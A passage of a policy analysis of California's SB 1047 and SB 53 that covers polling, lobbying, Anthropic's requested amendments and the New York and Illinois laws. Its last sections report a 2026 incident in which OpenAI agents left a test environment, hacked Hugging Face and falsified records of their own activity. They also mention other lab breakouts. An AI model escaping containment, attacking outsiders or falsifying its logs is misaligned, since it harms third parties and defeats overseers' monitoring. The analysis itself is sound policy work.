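The last poll is the most useful because Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, helped write it. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that, after considering arguments from each side, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. This result is close to that of AIPI's July poll, which also presented both cases (AIPI, 2024). AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64% of the voters in the July poll who worked in technology supported the bill, so the industry's leaders did not speak for all of its workers.

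Real support among Californians was therefore probably about 60%, but few people had thought about the subject. Mowshowitz, who wanted the bill to pass, accepted this criticism of the polls. Voters who first hear of a bill from a pollster are unlikely to punish a governor for vetoing it, but an investor who has spent months fighting it will remember the decision. The polls make it unlikely that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to please voters, but they don't show whom he was trying to please, if anyone.

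### Newsom's record on technology bills

Governor Newsom's defenders could say that a governor controlled by the technology industry would not have signed 17 AI bills in a month. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, which could expose them to copyright claims. In September 2024 he also signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two trade groups that represent the largest social media companies. He had signed a children's online privacy law in 2022 and was angry when NetChoice sued to block it.

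But most of the 17 bills required little of the leading AI companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed measures such as guidance on AI in schools and restrictions on AI-generated sexual images. Astral Codex Ten suspected that Newsom signed such bills to look tough on AI after he had spared the industry the bill it feared. That is possible, but it can't explain SB 976, which affected the products of some very rich companies.

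Newsom has been more protective of companies when a bill would restrict what they can build or put on the market. In 2023 and again in 2024, he vetoed bills to require a human operator in driverless trucks, which the Teamsters, a powerful union in his party's coalition, supported. In October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children, and instead signed a narrower bill, SB 243, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Tech Policy Press reported that a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had spent more than $50,000 on advertisements in that fight, a small sum in a state of about 39 million people.

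This record is about equally consistent with donor influence and sincere belief. Newsom published a book about how technology could improve government in 2013, long before SB 1047, so that opinion did not depend on money from Meta or its rivals. Donors also tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a governor who sides with his donors may be doing what he would have done anyway.

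### Powerful supporters, and a second fight

SB 1047 also had rich and famous supporters. Elon Musk endorsed it, and Anthropic came close to doing so. More than a hundred people in Hollywood, another large California industry, asked Newsom to sign it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Musk's endorsement may have helped little, because he and Newsom had fallen out over politics, but Newsom would have disappointed someone with money and influence whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

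The legislature's votes also count against the simplest version of this explanation. Legislators, too, heard from lobbyists and needed donations, yet they passed SB 1047 by wide margins, even after Lofgren's personal appeals. If pressure decided the outcome, it must have swayed Newsom but not most legislators. His national ambitions and friendships in the industry could explain that difference, as could the fact that he alone would take the blame if the bill did harm.

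Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that industry groups then lobbied against SB 53 even though it lacked SB 1047's liability provisions. By September 2025, technology companies and investors had also put far more money into politics than a year earlier, and Newsom still wanted a national career, but he signed the bill. Donations, ambition and friendships existed in both years, so none of them alone can explain why he treated the two bills differently.

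A supporter of the pressure theory can answer that the industry had already won by 2025, because SB 53 was so much weaker. This answer has some merit, since a donor who would spend millions to defeat audits and liability may not do much about a transparency report, so Newsom could sign SB 53 with less political risk. But if both the veto and the signature count as proof of industry's power, the theory risks explaining any outcome. Supporting it requires some evidence that Newsom cared about who objected and not only about what they said.

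### Persuasion or pressure

Lobbyists can convince a governor that a bill is harmful, or make him fear the consequences of signing a bill he thinks is good. One phone call from a donor can do both, so lists of lobbyists and donations don't show which one influenced his decision.

Newsom's behaviour before the veto counts somewhat in favour of the view that political pressure decided the outcome. If he had come to believe that SB 1047 had a fixable fault, he could have asked Wiener to fix it, but Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his during the bill's passage. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed the driverless-truck bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047, he said he had offered amendments that its supporters turned down. However, he may have been silent on SB 1047 because he was undecided until September.

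Newsom gave some support to that second possibility. Backstage at the Salesforce conference, he had listened to two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign. He later said that SB 1047 was one of the rare bills where his decision could depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" had been. This suggests he was open to persuasion, but only people with access to him could be on such a call. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and godfather to Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him at the conference.

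Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that many officials in Sacramento could not judge what SB 1047 would do to the industry. After hearing so many warnings from people who worked in it, they may have decided that wrongly vetoing the bill was less risky than wrongly approving it. On this account, organised opposition mattered because of its size. A campaign that recruited enough founders, professors and members of Congress could make the bill look risky without threatening Newsom, even if he doubted each of their arguments.

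Kousser's account fits the evidence best. It explains why Newsom's stated reasons matched the bill poorly, and why a report from his own experts could make him comfortable with SB 53. Fear of donors may well have added to his caution, but nobody has produced a message or a witness to show that he would have signed SB 1047 without that fear.

### The edits nobody explained

Lobbying may have had its clearest effect on the text of SB 53. The Assembly appropriations committee considered the bill in private and released it on 29 August 2025 with an amendment that weakened it, and legislators made dozens more changes by 5 September. By then the bill no longer included third-party audits, whistleblower protection for contractors, or the duty to report model-weight thefts that had hurt nobody. The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.

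Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the outlet asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener's office said it was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said he could not remember many of the details.

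The same amendments also tightened the bill in one way, by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. That change probably originated in a public hearing where Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan challenged Wiener over why he had chosen 100. Nobody has traced the removal of the audits to a source. Industry had reason to want them removed, but Newsom's staff may have asked for the change independently, or Wiener may have offered it to secure Newsom's signature.

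Drafts marked with their authors' names, or letters between the companies and Newsom's staff, could settle whether lobbying and political interest decided the outcome. California's public-records law exempts the governor's correspondence, so Newsom would have to release the letters voluntarily.

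## Which concessions changed who supported the bills

The successive drafts of both bills are public, as are many of the companies' letters about them, though Newsom's correspondence is private. The drafts and letters show what the objectors asked for, what they got, and whether they then changed their position. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, is the most useful case because it listed its conditions before legislators met some of them.

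### Anthropic's conditions

On 23 July 2024, when SB 1047 was before the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a letter headed "support if amended". The company wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature made every change on its list, but "may or may not" support it if the legislature made only some of them.

Anthropic wanted developers of models that cost more than $100 million to publish a safety plan but decide its contents themselves. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan, lied about it or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

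The company's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own executives had spent months on its safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience building models would probably do worse. A company that expected to pay for a catastrophe would have a reason to find out what worked.

Anthropic also explained why a developer should be held responsible when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. A laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using the laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic therefore thought that developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuses and take reasonable steps against them.

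Anthropic asked for many changes. It wanted legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers, along with the references to perjury, the rules on uniform pricing, and the checks on customers of large computing clusters. It also wanted developers to have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and to have no whistleblower duties toward contractors, a group it thought could include anyone from data labelers to food vendors.

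Anthropic attributed much of the opposition to provisions like these, which it considered unnecessary to the bill's main purpose. It predicted that removing them could broaden support.

### What changed in August 2024

The appropriations committee approved the bill on 15 August with some of these changes. Wiener said he had made them partly at Anthropic's request, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. FastDemocracy's log shows that the Assembly amended the text on 19 and 22 August.

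Amendments to SB 1047 eliminated the Frontier Model Division. Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the division's three most important tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a board enlarged from five members to nine. The bill even became stricter in one respect, because the agency's rules would bind auditors, while the division's guidance would have been optional.

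The amendments removed the perjury penalty, although existing law on false documents still applied to developers' statements of compliance. They also replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics had read as close to a guarantee, with "reasonable care".

The last major change limited enforcement before harm occurred. The July draft had allowed large fines even without harm or an imminent threat, and the new text did not. The attorney general could still seek court orders, but the text no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among the possible orders.

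Wiener also made smaller concessions. For example, developers no longer had to specify their tests before training began, since they often work out what to test as they go. In return, they had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which earlier drafts required them to send only to the state.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the bill as "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic thought the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and expected companies like itself to be able to bear the burden.

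Anthropic still worried that courts could issue orders before any harm had occurred. It also worried that auditors would have to judge under binding state rules whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which could bring back the prescriptive regulation it had opposed. Legislators had not dropped the customer checks, extended the 72-hour deadline or narrowed the whistleblower protections enough for Anthropic. It thought all these problems were manageable if officials used their powers sensibly.

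Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's letter to Newsom amounted to support. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* counted Anthropic as a supporter in the end, while the Los Angeles Times reported that the letter did not endorse the bill. The newspaper was right, because Anthropic set out the pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision and never asked him to sign.

### The opponents who did not move

OpenAI sent Wiener its letter of opposition on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, six days after the committee approved the changes. Google and Meta also disapproved of the amended bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing".

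Some critics objected to the concessions themselves. Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked SC Media who would decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court would have decided, as in any negligence case, but that would not have reassured a company that wanted certainty.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, asked for a veto on 6 September, three weeks after the committee vote, complaining that the bill required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The bill by then required only reasonable care, so neither description was accurate. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later account of the year, called the bill "a moving target" that was hard to analyse. The complaint is fair, since the bill had ten amended versions, but the change from assurance to reasonable care was one of the best known,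 and the group also named liability among its remaining concerns.

The AI Alliance wrote in a statement on the possible veto that its concerns from May remained, including the burden on open-source developers. In NetChoice's joint letter, eight groups accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but thought no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault of regulating "model development instead of misuse".

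Anthropic took the opposite view. If an AI model is like a laptop, the law should punish the criminal who misuses it and leave the manufacturer alone, however carefully legislators define the manufacturer's duties. But if a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, the law has a reason to regulate the developer. Concessions can settle disagreements about deadlines or perjury, but not about whether the law should regulate developers at all.

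Anthropic's prediction was therefore wrong in 2024. Legislators removed the new office, the perjury penalty and the price rules, but no other large developer or major trade group dropped its opposition. Elon Musk's company xAI supported the bill, but there is no sign that the amendments persuaded it.

### The three versions of SB 53

Wiener started again in January 2025 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May, but the vote shows little about what senators thought of safety rules for frontier developers, because the bill did not yet contain any.

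Senator Scott Wiener added those rules on 9 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The bill protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers. Wiener called it a work in progress and invited further suggestions.

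The July version also required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 10–0. The vote was encouraging for Wiener but not a reliable guide to the bill's prospects, since the same committee had approved SB 1047 with no votes against.

The bill changed again on 5 September. In its analysis for a second hearing six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. Five of them removed much of its force:

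- The audits disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Developers had to report some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm.

The last of these changes exempted thefts of model weights from reporting if they had not yet hurt anyone. A report made after someone is hurt may come too late to help. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to civilisation, said that such a theft should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities.

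### Where the companies ended up

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the cuts. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That wording was much harsher about SB 1047 than Anthropic's letter to Newsom a year earlier.

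Anthropic might have endorsed SB 53 even without the September cuts. Its endorsement did not mention audits or the size of the fines, and the bill's July version already relied mainly on disclosure. Across the two bills, though, Anthropic got most of what it had asked for in July 2024.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers decide what their safety plans contain | Partly; a court could find a plan inadequate | Yes |
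| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over its main tasks | Yes |
| No customer checks for computing clusters | No | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident | No, 72 hours | Yes, unless lives are at imminent risk |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | No, though their employers' duties became lighter | Yes |
| No open-ended category of critical harm | No | Yes |
| Liability if a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes, through the reasonable-care standard | No new rule |

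The last row is surprising because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after calling liability for actual catastrophes the core of its own proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that under transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than that, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its published promises, but it does little to make those promises strong.

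No other large developer publicly supported the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political committee to resist regulation. But none of the three was on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents.

Their trade groups did most of the public arguing. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and two other business groups opposed SB 53 outright. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association were "oppose unless amended", meaning they might drop their opposition if they got certain changes.

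That gave SB 53 nine registered opponents, compared with the 165 companies and organisations that the San Francisco Public Press counted against SB 1047. The difference is large, even though the two figures may not cover the same stages and the committee warned that some groups had not had time to update their positions. NetChoice was not among the nine, although SB 53, like SB 1047, regulates developers instead of people who misuse their models. Its objection in principle to that approach was apparently not strong enough for it to register against a lighter bill.

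CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but objected to what remained. They called the reduced fine excessive for a paperwork error. They also argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. Transformer had noted earlier in the summer that the industry's complaints changed as the bill did.

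### What each concession achieved

The table below lists each main concession and the objection it addressed. Anthropic responded to the changes as a package, so its shift in position cannot be attributed to any single one.

| Concession | Objection answered | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047:** no Frontier Model Division | An inexperienced office would dictate safety methods | Anthropic, partly |
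| **SB 1047:** no perjury penalty | Developers could go to jail over a mistaken prediction | Anthropic, partly; Andreessen Horowitz stayed opposed |
| **SB 1047:** reasonable care | The bill demanded guarantees | Anthropic, partly; CalChamber repeated the complaint |
| **SB 1047:** fines only after harm or an imminent threat | The state could punish companies too early | Anthropic, partly; OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed |
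| **SB 1047:** $10 million fine-tuning threshold | The bill burdened people who modify open models | No known move; Mozilla and the AI Alliance stayed opposed |
| **SB 53:** no state standard of care, release ban or new liability for harm | The duties and legal risks were too heavy | Anthropic endorsed; far fewer groups registered against the bill; Newsom signed |
| **SB 53:** no audits | Not recorded | No known move |
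| **SB 53:** maximum fine of $1 million | Penalties were too high | No known move; CalChamber and its allies still objected |
| **SB 53:** $500 million revenue threshold | The bill burdened younger companies | No known move; CalChamber and its allies disliked any revenue test |
| **SB 53:** no protection for contractors | Whistleblower rules were too broad | Anthropic had asked for this; CalChamber and its allies still objected |
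| **SB 53:** some incidents reportable only after harm | Not recorded | No known move |

The August 2024 amendments addressed several specific objections fairly well, but only Anthropic changed its position. SB 53 left some prominent objections almost untouched, because it was still a state law, still selected models by compute, and still didn't cover dangerous models from small companies. Even so, most of the organised opposition faded. This suggests that opponents cared less about any one of their stated objections than about how much the law could require of frontier developers and what those developers would owe if something went wrong.

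*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the trade group CCIA, attributes the veto of SB 1047 to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. A month before publishing it, CCIA had complained that SB 53 focused on the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model. If CCIA was right about both bills, Newsom signed SB 53 despite much the same fault that had led him to veto SB 1047.

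SB 53 still binds companies to what they publish, but it drops SB 1047's standard that companies don't set themselves, the liability for falling short of it, and the power to stop a release. A company can budget for the remaining duties far more easily than for a court's verdict after a disaster.

Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since it had asked for developers to be liable after a catastrophe and objected mainly to officials telling them in advance how to prevent one. The content of its objection seems to have mattered in 2024, and its behaviour matched what it had said. The other large developers never offered a comparable list of changes that would have won their support.

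The removal of liability also coincided with the working group's report and with talks about the text that included Newsom's staff. Some opponents may have stayed quiet because they expected him to sign whatever came out of those talks. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* suggests more bluntly that opposition was mild because the bill was written to suit the industry.

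### New York tried stronger rules, then copied California

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Carnegie Endowment reported that it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Companies would have had 72 hours to report an incident, including the theft of a model, even if no one had been hurt yet. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. State officials could have read most of what companies redacted from their published safety plans.

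New York's RAISE Act did not withstand industry lobbying for long, though in autumn 2025 the San Francisco Public Press had suggested it might have held up better than California's bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended law no longer bars releases, and its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It keeps the 72-hour deadline and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

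New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes the following year. Hochul could therefore accept the bill and rewrite it, an option Newsom lacked. In effect, New York went from something like SB 1047 to something like SB 53 without a veto. If Newsom had been able to do the same in September 2024, California might have had a disclosure law a year earlier.

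In both California and New York, the legislature passed a limit on dangerous releases and the governor blocked it. This fits the suggestion that governors are more cautious than legislators because they take the blame alone. But Hochul also had a reason Newsom didn't have in 2024, because California had since adopted SB 53 and matching it would spare companies a second set of rules.

### Illinois brought back the audits

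Illinois went further than California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) found that the act largely resembled their laws but added annual compliance audits of large frontier developers by independent third parties. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on companies' own documents to having outsiders verify them.

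Illinois's audits are narrower than those in SB 1047. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois auditors check whether a company complies with its own standards. Under SB 1047, auditors would also have had to consider whether the company had taken reasonable care. A company with a weak safety plan could therefore pass an Illinois audit by following that plan. Illinois restored the audit requirement that California dropped in September 2025, but not SB 1047's outside standard of reasonable care, which California had also dropped.

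Audits seem to have been acceptable in themselves. Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, proposed them in a 2025 bill, and OpenAI called for independent audits at the federal level in the same month that Pritzker signed the Illinois law. SB 53 might well have become law with its audits, especially since they would not have started until 2030.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) argues that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California covering transparency and Illinois adding audits. If each state built on the last, the laws' similarity is weak evidence that three governors separately reached the same conclusion about what was acceptable.

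The objection to state regulation looks weaker as an explanation, because Hochul signed New York's law about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and Pritzker signed Illinois's seven months after it. Competition with China also did not stop Illinois from adding a duty that California had removed. All three states' laws put their heaviest duties on large developers, so complaints about selecting companies by size did not stop any of the governors from signing.

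The idea that thin evidence held lawmakers back fits events somewhat better. Illinois imposed a stronger duty nearly two years after Newsom's veto, when officials knew much more about what frontier models could do. But even with better evidence of danger, none of the three states has imposed a general duty of reasonable care on frontier developers.

Concern for the local industry, whether sincere or political, fits the differences between the states well. All five companies that the San Francisco Public Press identified as covered by SB 53 are in the Bay Area. Pritzker, who signed the strictest of the three laws, had far fewer of their jobs and much less of their tax revenue to protect than Newsom did. The objection about open models is harder to judge. New York's ban on risky releases would have affected open-weight developers most, but it would also have applied to companies that keep their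 weights private, so removing it helped both.

Lobbying could explain why New York's bill became weaker, but it is a less convincing explanation for Illinois, where the industry's money and national political committees did not keep audits out of the law. It would explain Illinois better if the industry mainly wanted to avoid liability and limits on releasing models. Companies can accept an auditor who checks whether they keep their own promises, and none of the three laws makes them liable for a catastrophe that happens while they are keeping those promises.

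## Whether a real AI incident weakened the objections

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no AI system was known to have escaped its developer's control and attacked another company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts AI models and had joined Mozilla in criticising SB 1047. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

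The break-in gave a reason to reconsider to anyone who had opposed SB 1047 because the dangers it addressed seemed hypothetical. It gave much less reason to those who mainly objected to cost, liability or state control, because it did not make the bill cheaper or less intrusive. The opponents' reactions are therefore some evidence of what they had cared about in 2024.

The break-in injured no one, so a sceptic could still call SB 1047's mass-casualty harms hypothetical, but it was much harder to say that about models acting against their developer's wishes. In November 2026 Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns".

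### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a homeland security official at Cal OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI was clearly subject to the law, since it had far more than $500 million in revenue and had trained models above the compute threshold. It also didn't matter that one of the models was unreleased, since the text archived by AGORA requires incident reports to state whether internal use was involved. The explanation must therefore lie in the four kinds of event that the law counts as critical safety incidents.

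| Kind of incident | How the break-in compares | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, alteration of or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Nobody died or suffered injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | The conduct fits, but the scale does not | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
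| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some evidence of deception; the rest is open to argument | Arguable |

The agents' conduct fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody has reported losses close to the definition's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer might argue that a smaller harm from the same danger should count, but the most natural reading is that a risk of catastrophe "materialises" only when the catastrophe happens.

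Deception is the hardest of SB 53's reporting categories to rule in or out here. Under the law, a model's deception can be reportable even if it causes no harm, and the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore not quite right when it reported in July that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and by KQED's own account, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

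In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported that agents had falsified some records of their own activity. Snow had already testified by then, so he may not have known this.

The deception would also have had to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one AI company fell far short of killing 50 people. The state could reply that agents willing to deceive their developer and attack an outsider might do far more damage to a hospital or a power company. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase is material. Snow's conclusion was therefore clearly right about three kinds of incident but debatable about deception.

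A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but this incident was unusual because the attacker was the company's own AI. Legislators had this kind of event in mind when they listed loss of control among the dangers in SB 53's findings, but they then narrowed the reporting rule to address opponents' concerns.

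SB 53 still had some bearing on the break-in, because OpenAI's published framework had to address the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Breaking a promise in that framework could bring a fine even if the incident was not reportable. But someone has to check whether the company kept its promise, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

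### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, because the bill had several ways to trigger a report. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarised its definition of an "AI safety incident" as an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm through one of four things:

- a covered model autonomously does something its user did not request;
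- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a covered model's weights, or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone makes unauthorised use of a covered model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The models were almost certainly expensive enough to be covered. The agents did something nobody had requested and OpenAI's controls failed to contain them, which fits two of the four conditions well. There is no public evidence that a model's weights escaped, and the break-in did not cause a critical harm.

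Wiener's claim is less certain on the requirement that the event demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed a danger that already existed. That is a reasonable reading, because a test that exposes a model's dangerous abilities does not make the model more dangerous. But agents loose on other companies' systems are more dangerous than the same agents in a sealed test, so the risk did rise while they were out. Wiener is probably right, because SB 1047 did not require anyone to be hurt first, and that requirement was the main obstacle under SB 53.

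SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours. The public might not have learned much sooner, since Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility within days. The larger gain could have been an earlier warning to the state, because OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity met the bill's definition of a safety incident, the state could have heard about it before the attack on Hugging Face.

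SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Its duty to assess a model and take reasonable care did not apply when a developer used the model only for testing, as OpenAI was doing. The bill did require developers, before they began training, to be able to shut down models under their control. That would have helped only if OpenAI had known to use it, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

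### What audits could have added

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to prevent incidents of this kind. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI let them, and OpenAI set the limits. They could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity went back to May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Calvin praised their report but said it left open what the company had known and when.

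An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to consider those safeguards, because the audit covered whether the developer had taken reasonable care. OpenAI could not have excluded them from the audit by agreement, and it would have had to publish a redacted version of the result. An auditor might also have noticed weak monitoring of internal tests before anything went wrong.

But the bill required only one audit a year, starting in 2026, so OpenAI's first audit might not have been finished by July. An auditor who visits once a year also cannot catch agents during an attack, and could easily have approved a containment system that looked sound on paper.

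A faster report would not have guaranteed an investigation either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that OpenAI told European Union authorities about the break-in, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. SB 1047 also had no such requirement for individual incidents, and its closest provision was a yearly audit.

### Who changed position

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin reported that no major AI lab had previously called for changes to the law. A year earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead.

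The company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that "could bypass" an outsider's security controls and expose the outsider's confidential information. Because of the word "could", behaviour would count even if it had not yet caused an injury. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

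This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in closely and other incidents less well. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for that attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. That would probably not count, because posting to a public site does not compromise anyone's confidential information. Nor would an episode described by Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. (A White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.)

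OpenAI's August request did not include SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its power to stop a release. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI went further in general terms, calling on governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers. But it still wanted "harmonized frameworks", which is consistent with its earlier complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The break-in seems to have persuaded OpenAI that the state should hear about more kinds of incident, but there is little sign that it persuaded the company to accept liability.

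In Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna stood by their opposition to SB 1047. This fits Khanna's preference for federal rules, because a break-in at a California company does not show which government should respond. It is harder to reconcile with the eight members' complaint in 2024 that the dangers were hypothetical. If that had been their main reason for opposing the bill, at least one of them might have said the new evidence had changed their mind. But most of them made no comment, so the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that their main reason was something else.

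Newsom's office at first defended SB 53. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true. The Department of Technology must make recommendations each year about which models and developers the law covers, but it doesn't have to address the definition of a critical safety incident, which had caused the problem.

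Even Wiener was restrained at first. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and had worked hard with Newsom to write a bill the governor would sign. By September he was telling Mission Local that his 2024 critics had been wrong. He was running for Congress throughout, and had reason both to defend SB 53 and to remind voters of SB 1047.

### Investigations, audit laws and an executive order

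Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

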